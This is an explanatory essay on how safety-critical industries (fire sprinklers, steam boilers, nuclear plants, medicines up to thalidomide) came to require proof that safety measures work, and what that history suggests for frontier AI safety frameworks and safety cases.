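# How safety-critical industries came to require proof that safety measures work, and what could bring the same requirement to AI

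## The difference between stating a safety measure and showing that it works

A safety measure, or mitigation, is anything people do to make a harm less likely or less severe, such as fitting a relief valve to a boiler or filtering an AI model's answers. Makers of dangerous products have usually had such measures, but for much of the history of boilers, medicines, aircraft and oil platforms, they could sell or run their products without showing anyone that the measures worked. That changed in each industry at different times and for different reasons. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face an early and unsettled form of the same demand for proof.

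Safety-critical industries moved from *asserted safety* to *demonstrated safety*. Safety is asserted when the maker states that a product is safe, or that measures are in place, and nobody requires evidence that they work. Safety is demonstrated when the maker must give evidence that the measures achieve their purpose to someone who can reject it. If the recipient has no power to reject the evidence, safety is still only asserted, however much evidence the maker provides. The evidence must address *efficacy*, the degree to which a measure or a drug produces the effect its maker claims for it. People often offer evidence of something else instead, and the example of a fire sprinkler shows how easily that happens.

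### Fitted, maintained, effective

The owner of a warehouse can make three different claims about its sprinkler system: that it is fitted, that contractors maintain it as promised, and that it is effective, meaning that it puts out or holds back the fires it is there for. An inspector can confirm that the system is fitted by walking round the building, and that it is maintained by reading the service log. Neither check can establish that it is effective, because that depends on what is burning, how fast the fire grows, and how much water reaches it.

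A fire at a paint warehouse in Dayton, Ohio, clearly illustrates this difference. In May 1987, a worker on a lift truck knocked over some cans of flammable liquid, and a spark probably ignited it. The building held over 1.5 million gallons of paint and related products. It had sprinklers, a pump that could supply 2,500 gallons a minute, and a fire wall. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Sherwin-Williams Paint Warehouse Fire* (1987) found that the sprinklers had activated but the fire had overwhelmed them almost at once. Flames were through the roof when the first crews arrived, about six minutes after dispatch. The fire caused $32 million in losses.

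As far as the investigators could tell, the warehouse complied with the Ohio Building Code. The code allowed a warehouse of any size if it had sprinklers throughout, but set no standard for sprinklers in a building full of flammable liquid. An official could therefore have correctly approved the building without considering a paint fire. The roof vents, which were also a safety measure, opened early, and Dayton's fire chief suggested that they may have let out heat that would otherwise have set off more sprinklers. Two measures that each look sensible can work against each other, and checking each one separately will not reveal this.

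The fault can also lie in the sprinkler head. In 1998 the manufacturer Central Sprinkler recalled about 8.4 million heads of its Omega brand. The recall notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, CPSC (1998), reports that between 30 and 40% of the Omegas removed from buildings for testing failed to activate properly, and that in some buildings all of them failed. The commission had reports of 17 fires in which Omegas had not functioned. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body, had listed the heads as approved products, and CPSC's *Central Sprinkler Corporation and Central Sprinkler Co., Complaint* (1998) describes a design meant to meet the standard industry specifications. An owner could have bought the approved part, kept perfect records, and still had sprinklers that would not activate in a fire. CPSC (2003) announced an update to another Central recall, which covered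 35 million heads, because corrosion or contaminants in the water could keep them from activating. A laboratory test of a new head is weak evidence that it will still work after years on a pipe filled with water.

The fire that destroyed a 1.2-million-square-foot warehouse in Plainfield, Indiana in March 2022, at a cost of more than $500 million, is harder to interpret. The National Fallen Firefighters Foundation's *Mega-Warehouse Fire Incident Analysis* (2025) reports that the building's fire protection systems met current standards and that qualified contractors regularly inspected and tested them. Technicians had tested the water-flow switches that morning, and the alarm panel returned to a fully clear status 24 seconds before the first smoke detector went off.

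The sprinklers at Plainfield did control the original fire, and firefighters put out the rest with a single hose. Believing the fire was out, they then shut down the pumps, and within minutes a second fire higher up was out of control. The analysts think it had probably spread upwards in the first few minutes and smouldered unseen, though they concede that nobody can prove this. They assume the roof sprinklers would have controlled the second fire if the water had stayed on. They also found that the designers had calculated for a fire on only one storage level and had not allowed for the rack and roof sprinklers running together. So whether the system worked depended on an assumption about how fires spread and on a decision by people who did not work for the owner, neither of which would appear in a maintenance log.

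None of this means that sprinklers are useless. There is good evidence that they work, and it is evidence of a different kind, because it comes from what happened in fires. Bieber, in *NFPA sprinkler statistics*, an article for the German testing body VdS, summarises a 2024 study by the National Fire Protection Association, which writes the main American sprinkler standard. In fires large enough to set them off, sprinklers operated 92% of the time. Where they operated, they were effective 97% of the time. The chance that a system both runs and does its job is the product of the two:

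0.92 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89

The failures in the remaining 11% of fires have very different causes depending on whether the water ever came on. The percentages below are from Bieber.

| Reason | Systems that did not operate | Systems that operated but were not effective |
|---|---|---|
| System turned off | 61 | – |
| Manual intervention | 15 | 2 |
| Damaged components | 9 | 6 |
| Lack of maintenance | 9 | 4 |
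| Wrong type of system for the fire | 6 | 10 |
| Water did not reach the fire | – | 48 |
| Too little water for the fire | – | 30 |

Inspection clearly helps with the failures in the middle column, since it can find a system that someone has turned off. It helps much less with those in the right-hand column, where the sprinklers ran but did not control the fire. Poor maintenance explains 4% of those cases, while the wrong system, too little water, or water in the wrong place explains 88%. Bieber gives the example of a hotel that turns a store for chairs into a store for foam mattresses. The contractor still services the same sprinklers, but they would now have to control a different kind of fire.

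The efficacy of sprinklers is hard to measure, even though they are simple devices and there are tens of thousands of fires a year to learn from. Homes with sprinklers had 0.9 deaths per 1,000 fires, against 8.3 in homes without, but the two groups of homes may differ in other ways too. In factories and warehouses, the study found no reduction in property damage. Bieber's plausible explanation is that owners put sprinklers where they expect the worst fires, which would make the sprinklers look less effective than they are. The records also come from fire officers who are not sprinkler specialists. After the Dayton fire, the officer who filled in the form entered the sprinklers' performance as "other", and the U.S. Fire Administration noted that an analyst working from such forms would not have counted this clear failure.

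In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the distinction safety engineers draw between *verification*, which checks that a system meets its safety requirements, and *requirements validation*, which checks that those requirements actually remove or reduce the hazards. The Dayton sprinklers would have passed verification against the Ohio code, but nobody had validated the code against burning paint. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical systems, hold that all accidents in modern aviation trace back to failures of validation rather than verification. If they are right, verification, which is easier to carry out, is also less likely to find fatal hazards.

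### Who has to prove what

The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing. In the Omega case, it fell on the commission's staff and on customers rather than on Central, which had made the sprinkler heads since 1982. In 1998 the staff had to bring a complaint and argue that the heads were defective, and without test results they would have had little to argue with. They also asked for an order that Central stop requiring building owners to prove, through performance tests, that their sprinklers did not work before it would remedy anything.

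Under *premarket approval*, the maker must provide evidence for a product, and nobody may sell or use it until an authority has accepted that evidence, as with new medicines. A product without enough evidence stays off the market, whereas the Omega sprinkler heads would have stayed on ceilings if nobody had produced evidence against them.

Rules also differ in what the maker has to show. A *prescriptive rule* specifies what to build or do, such as how thick the steel must be or that a large warehouse must have sprinklers throughout. It is easy to follow and enforce, but it protects people only as well as the people who wrote it foresaw the danger. A *goal-setting rule* specifies the result, and the maker must choose how to achieve it and show that the chosen method is sufficient. This suits new technology better, but somebody has to judge whether the maker has succeeded.

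Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), relies heavily on one such goal, which is that employers must reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a measure only by showing that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, ALARP may require an employer to adopt a measure that costs more than it is worth, and the larger the risk, the further the cost can exceed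 the benefit.

In practice, HSE's inspectors settle most cases by comparing a site with recognised good practice, which is fairly close to enforcing a prescriptive rule. An employer who wants to do something different must show that the alternative would control the risk at least as well. Weighing from first principles is mainly for complex cases, including new technologies that have no established good practice yet. The fuller guidelines for inspectors date from 2001, and HSE was reviewing them in June 2025.

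A maker who has to show that a goal has been met usually writes a *safety case*: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of offshore oil platforms and builders of nuclear plants write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a warehouse, the objective might be that a fire on any storage level stays on that level. The argument would explain why the sprinklers achieve this, and the evidence might be test burns of the goods in question. The scope would state the conditions, such as cardboard cartons up to a certain height and no paint. If Plainfield's designers had written a safety case, their assumption of a fire on one level would have appeared in it as a claim that a reviewer could challenge.

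Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, so it is not enough that the design follows a standard or that the maker used the best available tests. The system is presumed unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases themselves are effective. Most practitioners think they work, but critics reply that an adequate case is very hard to write and review, and that a poor one gives false assurance.

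Any arrangement for proving safety, whatever the industry, has to answer four questions:

1. Who must supply the evidence?
2. What counts as evidence?
3. Who judges it?
4. What happens if it is missing?

In the 1998 Omega sprinkler case, the commission's staff supplied the evidence, which came from tests on heads from real buildings, and the commission itself judged it. Without that evidence, the heads would have stayed where they were. Regulation of boilers, medicines, aircraft and oil platforms came to answer these questions differently, and in some of these industries one answer changed decades before the others. The consequence of missing evidence is especially important because a maker who loses nothing by having no evidence has little reason to look for any.

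These questions arise for AI because frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, make their safety promises in published frameworks. These set out which dangers the companies test for and which measures they will apply. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025. It also found no clear methods for setting an acceptable level of risk or deciding which measures are appropriate to it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to judge whether the planned measures would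 be adequate. The scores apply only to the documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. Outsiders have had few ways to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes external assessments of compliance as limited and notes that no standardised external audits exist. Even if an auditor confirmed that a developer had applied every measure on its list, that would be like confirming that a sprinkler system is fitted and maintained. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case would also have to justify the framework by explaining why a developer that follows it avoids unacceptable risk.

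## Insurers that demanded inspection: steam boilers from 1866 and nuclear plants from 1979

An insurer that has promised to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to find out whether safety measures work. In the United States, insurers sent inspectors into factory boiler rooms for this reason decades before most states had boiler laws. A century later, insurers helped sustain a system in which the operators of nuclear plants inspect one another. Insurers can refuse cover or charge more for it, but they cannot forbid anyone to run a boiler or a reactor, and the threat of losing cover or paying more has been much more effective in some industries than in others.

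### A policy that came with an inspector

On 27 April 1865, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. The boat was carrying several times its legal number of passengers, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps, and well over a thousand people died. Congress had required inspection of passenger steamboats' boilers since 1838, but factory boilers were mostly unregulated. At the time, a boiler exploded somewhere in the United States about every four days.

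Members of the Polytechnic Club, a discussion group in Hartford, Connecticut, had been debating these explosions since the 1850s. They thought the explosions had ordinary causes, such as weak plates and neglected valves, which a competent person could find in advance. Many other people blamed fate or some mysterious property of steam. After the *Sultana*, some of the club's members founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB, which dates its founding to 30 June 1866. HSB's company history describes insurance as an incentive for inspection. An owner who would never have paid for an inspector might let one in to get a policy.

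The arrangement also suited the company, which collected the premium whether or not the boiler burst and so profited whenever its inspectors prevented an explosion for less than the claim would have cost. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, from April 1869, gives an example from that month. One of the 2,500 boilers then in the company's care, in Providence, had been slightly damaged. An inspector went there at once and examined the ruptured sheet of metal, and the company paid for the repair.

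A Canadian insurer came to the same arrangement without planning it. Its founders set up the Canadian Steam Users Insurance Association in 1875, and HSB Canada's *Brief History* acknowledges that the earliest records do not mention preventing accidents by inspection. Inspection soon became central to the business, and in 1882 the firm renamed itself the Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company of Canada. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that inspection paid for itself and did not depend on reform-minded founders.

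Inspectors got their most direct evidence from the *hydrostatic test*. The inspector fills the boiler completely with cold water, closes every opening, and pumps in more water until the pressure is well above the boiler's working pressure. A boiler meant to work at 100 pounds per square inch might have to hold 150. The inspector then looks for leaks, bulges and seams that have moved. The test is reasonably safe because water hardly compresses and so stores little energy. A weak boiler will split or leak during the test, without the explosion that could bring down the building if it failed while full of steam.

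The test directly checks the most important claim, that this particular shell can hold more than its working pressure, whereas checking the plates against a specification does not. But the test proves this only for the day it is done. Corrosion can thin the metal afterwards, and a crack can grow unseen under the overlap of a riveted seam. The test also cannot show that the safety valve will open, or that the man tending the fire will keep enough water in the boiler. An insurer therefore had to keep sending inspectors back. It also had reason to care about how makers built boilers, and by HSB's account its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for boiler design, manufacture and maintenance.

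### Brockton and the boiler code

All of this applied only to owners who bought a policy. An average of more than 200 American boilers exploded each year during the 1880s, compared with about 90 a year when the company opened. The country also had far more boilers by then, with over 100,000 in use by 1890, so roughly two in every thousand were exploding each year. Without a count of boilers for 1866, these totals do not show whether the risk from each boiler had risen or fallen. Even a low explosion rate among insured boilers would be weak evidence that inspection worked, because careful owners were probably more likely to want a policy and the company could turn away the worst boilers.

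A boiler explosion at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on 20 March 1905 led to a change in the law. According to the New England Historical Society, the factory was running its old boiler because the newer one, installed two years earlier, was shut down for maintenance after a hard winter. The old boiler exploded, the four-storey building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. Another industrial boiler exploded in Massachusetts the next year.

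According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, an account by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a five-person Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short document, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. The document set pressure limits, including 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron systems, and gave guidelines for the performance of plugs and rivets. In 1914 ASME published the first edition of its Boiler Code, despite opposition from manufacturers and railway managers.

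These rules were prescriptive and drew on decades of experience of how boilers failed. Their main advantage over insurance was that, once a state adopted them, they also bound owners who had no policy. But states adopted them unevenly. In 2005 the National Board, an association of boiler inspectors, was still explaining why South Carolina had taken so long to pass a boiler law.

Boiler explosions that kill dozens of people are now very rare in the United States. The inspectors and the code probably deserve much of the credit, but other things changed over the same decades. Makers moved from riveted seams to welded ones and used better steel, automatic controls took over monitoring the water level, and electric motors replaced the steam engines on factory floors. No state held these other changes constant while it introduced inspection, so it is impossible to tell from the history how much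 each contributed.

### Nuclear operators as one another's inspectors

In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. In October, the presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to any stricter federal rules. Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

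Fear for the whole industry motivated nuclear operators more than any insurer did. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote the head of Detroit Edison telling other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The country had other ways to make electricity, so one more accident anywhere could have closed every plant. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where a bank can expect to survive a rival's disaster because the economy cannot do without banks.

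In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling held INPO up as a model for oil companies and described its inspections. INPO visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other companies' plants who joined for that one visit. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them on site. The team watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and looked at training, maintenance and how the plant corrected its own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

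Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives as a group and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant would shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. The public never saw the grades, though INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants.

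Insurance gave operators a financial reason to yield to this peer pressure. Trout (2025) explains the link in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, drawing on Gudgel's (2023) history of nuclear insurance, *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants. NEIL insures only INPO members and uses INPO's findings to help decide cover and premiums. An operator that refused inspection would therefore need another insurer for a plant worth billions of dollars. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), NEIL covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, so the operator would have few alternatives.

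The plant owners control INPO, not the insurer. Devanney, a critic of INPO, points this out and complains that, with no competitor, it has grown bloated and obsessed with paperwork. The regulator matters too. In one case that Trout describes, peer pressure had evidently not been enough, and INPO brought about the removal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the NRC.

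Insurance alone did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. The plant's operators already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies that employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those its inspectors rate poorly. Trout takes the accident as a sign that mutuals do this job better than insurers owned by outside shareholders, but admits that nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without ANI.

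INPO's admirers often cite how much of the time reactors run as evidence that it made them safer, but that figure measures reliability. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) puts it at about 60% for the year after the accident and over 90% by the late 2000s. Taylor and Wolak's figures show the rise beginning from below 50% in the early 1970s, before INPO existed.

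The accident record is better evidence. Trout cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from premiums and found insurers were allowing for serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The government's own estimate was once in 20,000. In 1992, a study of actual events found that the insurers had been closer to the truth. About 100 reactors ran for the three decades after Three Mile Island, so at the insurers' rate the country should have had around seven such accidents:

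100 reactors × 30 years ÷ 400 ≈ 7.5

Taylor and Wolak report no major incident in that time. If the insurers' figure was roughly right for the 1970s, the risk must have fallen a great deal. INPO is a plausible cause, but the NRC tightened its own requirements after the same accident, and we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

### The cap on nuclear liability

Insurers could cover nuclear plants only because Congress capped the industry's liability to the public for accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Earlier in the 1950s, utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the cap works today.

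Each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If damage to the public exceeds that, every large reactor in the country owes a share of the rest, up to about $158 million each, or $165.9 million with a 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the most that the industry can owe for one accident is

$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

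Congress would have to decide whether anyone paid for damage beyond that. In return, the owner accepts all liability for the accident and, after a severe release of radiation, gives up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless.

The largest claims so far, from Three Mile Island, came to about $71 million, far below the cap. Supporters say the act guarantees prompt compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Critics call it a subsidy, because the owners do not pay for the worst accidents they could cause. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for a comparable accident would be $47.8 billion.

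The cap also gives the insurer less reason to demand proof that safety measures work. ANI loses the same $500 million whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it gains nothing from a measure that only makes the worst accidents less severe. Congress added the shared second layer in 1975. It should give operators a reason to watch one another, since each must help pay for the others' accidents, but they set up no inspection body until after Three Mile Island. Trout's explanation is that a bill that arrives only after a disaster is easier to ignore than a premium due every year.

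### When an insurer has reason to demand proof

A simple example shows what the insurer has to weigh. Suppose that two boilers in every thousand explode each year and that each explosion costs the insurer $10,000. The expected cost of claims is then $20 per boiler. If a yearly inspection costs $5 and halves the risk, the insurer spends $10 on claims and $5 on the inspector, and saves $5. In general, an inspection is worth paying for when

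(risk without it − risk with it) × payout > cost of the inspection

For this to lead to a real demand for proof, four conditions have to hold.

1. **Losses are frequent enough to price.** The insurer has to know roughly how large the risk is and how much the inspection reduces it. With 2,500 boilers at the rate in the example, it would see about five explosions a year and soon learn which kinds of boiler fail. Nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from and relied on engineering judgement instead, with some success. Trout's other cases suggest that insurers cope with rare disasters if they have thought of them in advance. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of a given amount of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

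2. **There is a test that the insurer can carry out.** The hydrostatic test was cheap and had a clear result. Nobody can test a reactor by letting it melt, so inspectors judge the plant and its people. ANI's ratings do tend to agree with those of the NRC and INPO, which is reassuring, but three inspectors can share the same blind spot. Insurers that cover cyberattacks often insist on a second step at login, such as a code sent to a phone. They can easily confirm that a company has this measure, but that is like confirming that a warehouse has sprinklers.

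3. **The insurer can pay for the worst case.** A boiler explosion could kill dozens of people without ruining a well-run insurer. NEIL aims to hold enough money for two losses at the full limit of its policies. If the worst case is too big, insurers stay out of the market or exclude the danger from their policies, as some have begun to do with AI, and then they have no financial reason to ask whether the precautions work.

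4. **No rival will insure without the test.** Once an owner has repaired a boiler on the first insurer's advice, a competitor can offer cover for little more than the $10 of expected claims, without having paid for the inspector. A competitor that wants customers quickly may also skip the test and charge too little. NEIL and ANI face almost no competition of this kind. The owner must also be unable to go without insurance, or to buy it from a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. For boilers, only the law could close off the option of having no policy.

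### How far insurers can replace regulators

Scholars disagree about how often these conditions hold. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that insurers can regulate safety better than governments because they are better at collecting and using the information needed to set standards. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this hope is greatly exaggerated.

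Abraham and Schwarcz's main objection concerns *moral hazard*, the tendency of people to take less care once somebody else will pay for the damage. They argue that most of what insurers do about safety only undoes carelessness that the insurance itself caused. A driver who becomes careless after buying a policy, and careful again because the insurer watches, is no safer than before. Insurance counts as regulation only if it makes people safer than they would be without it. They think this is uncommon, partly because a competing insurer can take the benefit of what the first one spends on prevention.

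Avraham and Porat (2023) go further in *The Dark Side of Insurance*. They argue that although each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents, insurers as a group need the world to stay risky or they would have nothing to sell. A liability insurer can also cut its losses without preventing any harm, since it pays only when someone wins a claim. Trout, who is largely on the other side of the debate, accepts that some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who keep damaging findings hidden, and that insurers covering employment disputes have mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits.

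Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, accepts Abraham and Schwarcz's definition and asks when insurance meets it. The evidence on pollution is mixed. For small, frequent spills, insured companies sometimes pollute more or improve only slightly, but insurance seems to reduce the harm from catastrophic risks such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. Trout's explanation is that managers tend to neglect rare disasters, while an insurer with a great deal of money at stake has to take them seriously. Nearly all the best-known successes also involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, so the customers keep the savings from avoided accidents.

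This reply contains substantial concessions. The favourable case is a specialist insurer that faces little competition and covers a few large companies against disasters that ordinary policies exclude. Trout does not expect a market to produce such an insurer unaided. Nuclear power had a federal liability cap, compulsory insurance and a regulator that could close plants, but its operators still did not begin inspecting one another until after a meltdown.

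## Medicines from 1906 to 1962: from honest labels to proof of effect

Medicines, like boilers, had private inspectors before any law required proof. In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main body of American doctors, set up a council that checked drugs for a fee and gave a seal to those it accepted. The AMA's journal carried advertisements only for drugs with the seal. As Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the council had no money for clinical studies and no authority to demand them, so it relied heavily on the opinions of respected specialists. A maker who advertised directly to the public did not need the seal. The AMA stopped awarding it in 1955, which opened its journals to far more advertising.

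Congress introduced the demand for proof in three steps. It required truthful labels from 1906, evidence that a new drug was safe from 1938, and evidence that the drug was also effective from 1962. A drug disaster came shortly before each of the two later laws, but the disaster that led Congress to pass the 1962 law had little to do with effectiveness, the law's main requirement.

### A truthful label

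The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs from trade between the states. Drugs had to meet standards of strength and purity, and labels had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol and opium. Junod thinks this labeling requirement alone led many manufacturers to give up dangerous ingredients. But manufacturers did not have to send the government anything before they sold a drug. Meadows (2006) writes in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* that the government had to prove a label was false and misleading before it could take a drug off the market.

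In 1911, in a case over a worthless cancer treatment that the government had seized, the Supreme Court narrowed the law further. It held that the act covered false statements about what a drug contained, but not about what it cured. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned false claims of a cure only if the seller intended to defraud the buyer, so the government had to prove what the seller believed.

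That was very hard to do, as the case of Banbar showed in the 1930s. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh, sold this extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes, and some diabetics were giving up insulin to take it. When the government took him to court, Barlett produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that their writers had died of diabetes. The jury still found for Barlett, whose lawyer had argued that a man who received such letters could not have known that his product was useless. The rule therefore favored sellers who had never tested their products.

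### Elixir Sulfanilamide

By then the Bureau of Chemistry, which enforced the act, had become the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and its officials wanted a stronger law. A senator introduced a bill in 1933, but it stalled.

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective drug for streptococcal infections, and patients took it as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and in September the company shipped it all over the country as Elixir Sulfanilamide. Nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. A few simple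 animal experiments or a look through the medical journals would have shown that it was.

The elixir killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to Akst (2013), in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. (Meadows gives 107.) They died of kidney failure over one to three weeks, in great pain. Practically all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the remaining bottles, and one inspector found one on a patient's grave. Of the 240 gallons made, they and their helpers recovered all but about six. At that rate, the recovered bottles could have killed roughly 4,000 more people:

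105 deaths ÷ 5.9 gallons × 234 gallons ≈ 4,200

The FDA could seize the bottles only because the product was called an "elixir", which implied a solution in alcohol. It contained no alcohol, so it was misbranded. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal authority to recover it. The ingredients were what the company had said they were. The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, regretted the deaths but said there had been no error in manufacture and that he did not feel "any responsibility on our part". He was largely right about his legal duties before the sale.

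### Safety before sale

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938 required the maker of a new drug to send the FDA an application before selling it, with evidence of safety from "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". This was a direct response to the elixir, which the act would have stopped. Junod finds that the requirement passed with relatively little discussion.

Under the act, a maker could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. This fell short of full premarket approval, and a drug with poor evidence would reach the market if a busy official forgot about it. Makers had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

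The act also removed the need to prove intent to defraud, so the government could now act against a product like Banbar. But it still did not require makers to show that a drug worked. FDA officials partly filled this gap by interpreting the law to let them refuse many worthless drugs for cancer and diabetes as unsafe. Banbar illustrates the reasoning, since a harmless extract can kill a diabetic who takes it in place of insulin. This argument is much harder to make about a useless cold remedy, because the patient gives up nothing important by taking it.

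### Kefauver's hearings

In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry to examine its prices. His staff had found very high markups, first on antibiotics, and he was considering changes to patent law to bring prices down.

The companies defended their prices by pointing to the cost of research, including clinical trials. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later said that they had "stepped right into the bear trap", because the senators then asked what the research consisted of. Goodrich had read the applications and thought they contained "a bunch of testimonials". A company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, and one of them would write back that he had "tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine".

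Such a letter is weak evidence because most people with a minor illness do fine anyway. To find out what a drug does, an investigator has to compare patients who take it with a *control group* of similar patients who do not. Patients are best assigned to the groups at random, since doctors otherwise tend to pick their healthier patients for the new treatment. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill had done this in a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948. The drug was in short supply, which made it easier to justify leaving some patients without it. The method was more than ten years old when the hearings began, but few companies used it. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group.

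Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology (the study of how drugs act in people), told the senators that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". He also objected that companies could give experimental drugs to patients without testing them on animals first. A former medical director of the drug company Squibb testified that research does produce many failures, as the industry kept saying, but that the trouble was that companies "market so many of their failures".

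Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that combined price measures with stronger FDA control over drug testing. The industry, the AMA and many medical researchers fought it. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann adds that members of Kefauver's own party opposed the bill and that the White House did not support it at first. By the summer of 1962 the bill had stalled.

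### Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA as a reviewer on 1 August 1960. About a month later her supervisors gave her an application from the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. It was about her second application, and they chose it because they expected no problems with a sleeping pill.

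In an oral history recorded for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that the application included about thirty doctors' reports, most of them "more testimonials than scientific studies". The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed the application also found gaps. The reviewers told Merrell within the 60 days that it was incomplete, and the company had to send in more information.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She thought this was a strange effect for a simple sleeping pill. She wondered what nine months of the drug might do to a fetus if a few months could damage an adult's nerves. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. The company offered to print a warning on the label but was unwilling to do a new study.

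Merrell kept pressing her and complained to her superior. Its representative, Joseph Murray, was especially disappointed to miss Christmas, when sedatives apparently sold best. In September 1961 Merrell brought its investigators to a meeting with the FDA, where they criticized the agency until somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Nobody had the data to answer. On 30 November, Murray told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects.

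Kelsey admitted that she was very surprised. Her objections had been largely theoretical and rested on the lack of evidence that thalidomide was safe. They were enough to keep the drug off the market because the 1938 act required Merrell to supply that evidence. Under the 1906 act, it could have started selling in 1960. Worldwide, thalidomide caused an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects, many of them missing or stunted limbs, and an unknown number of stillbirths.

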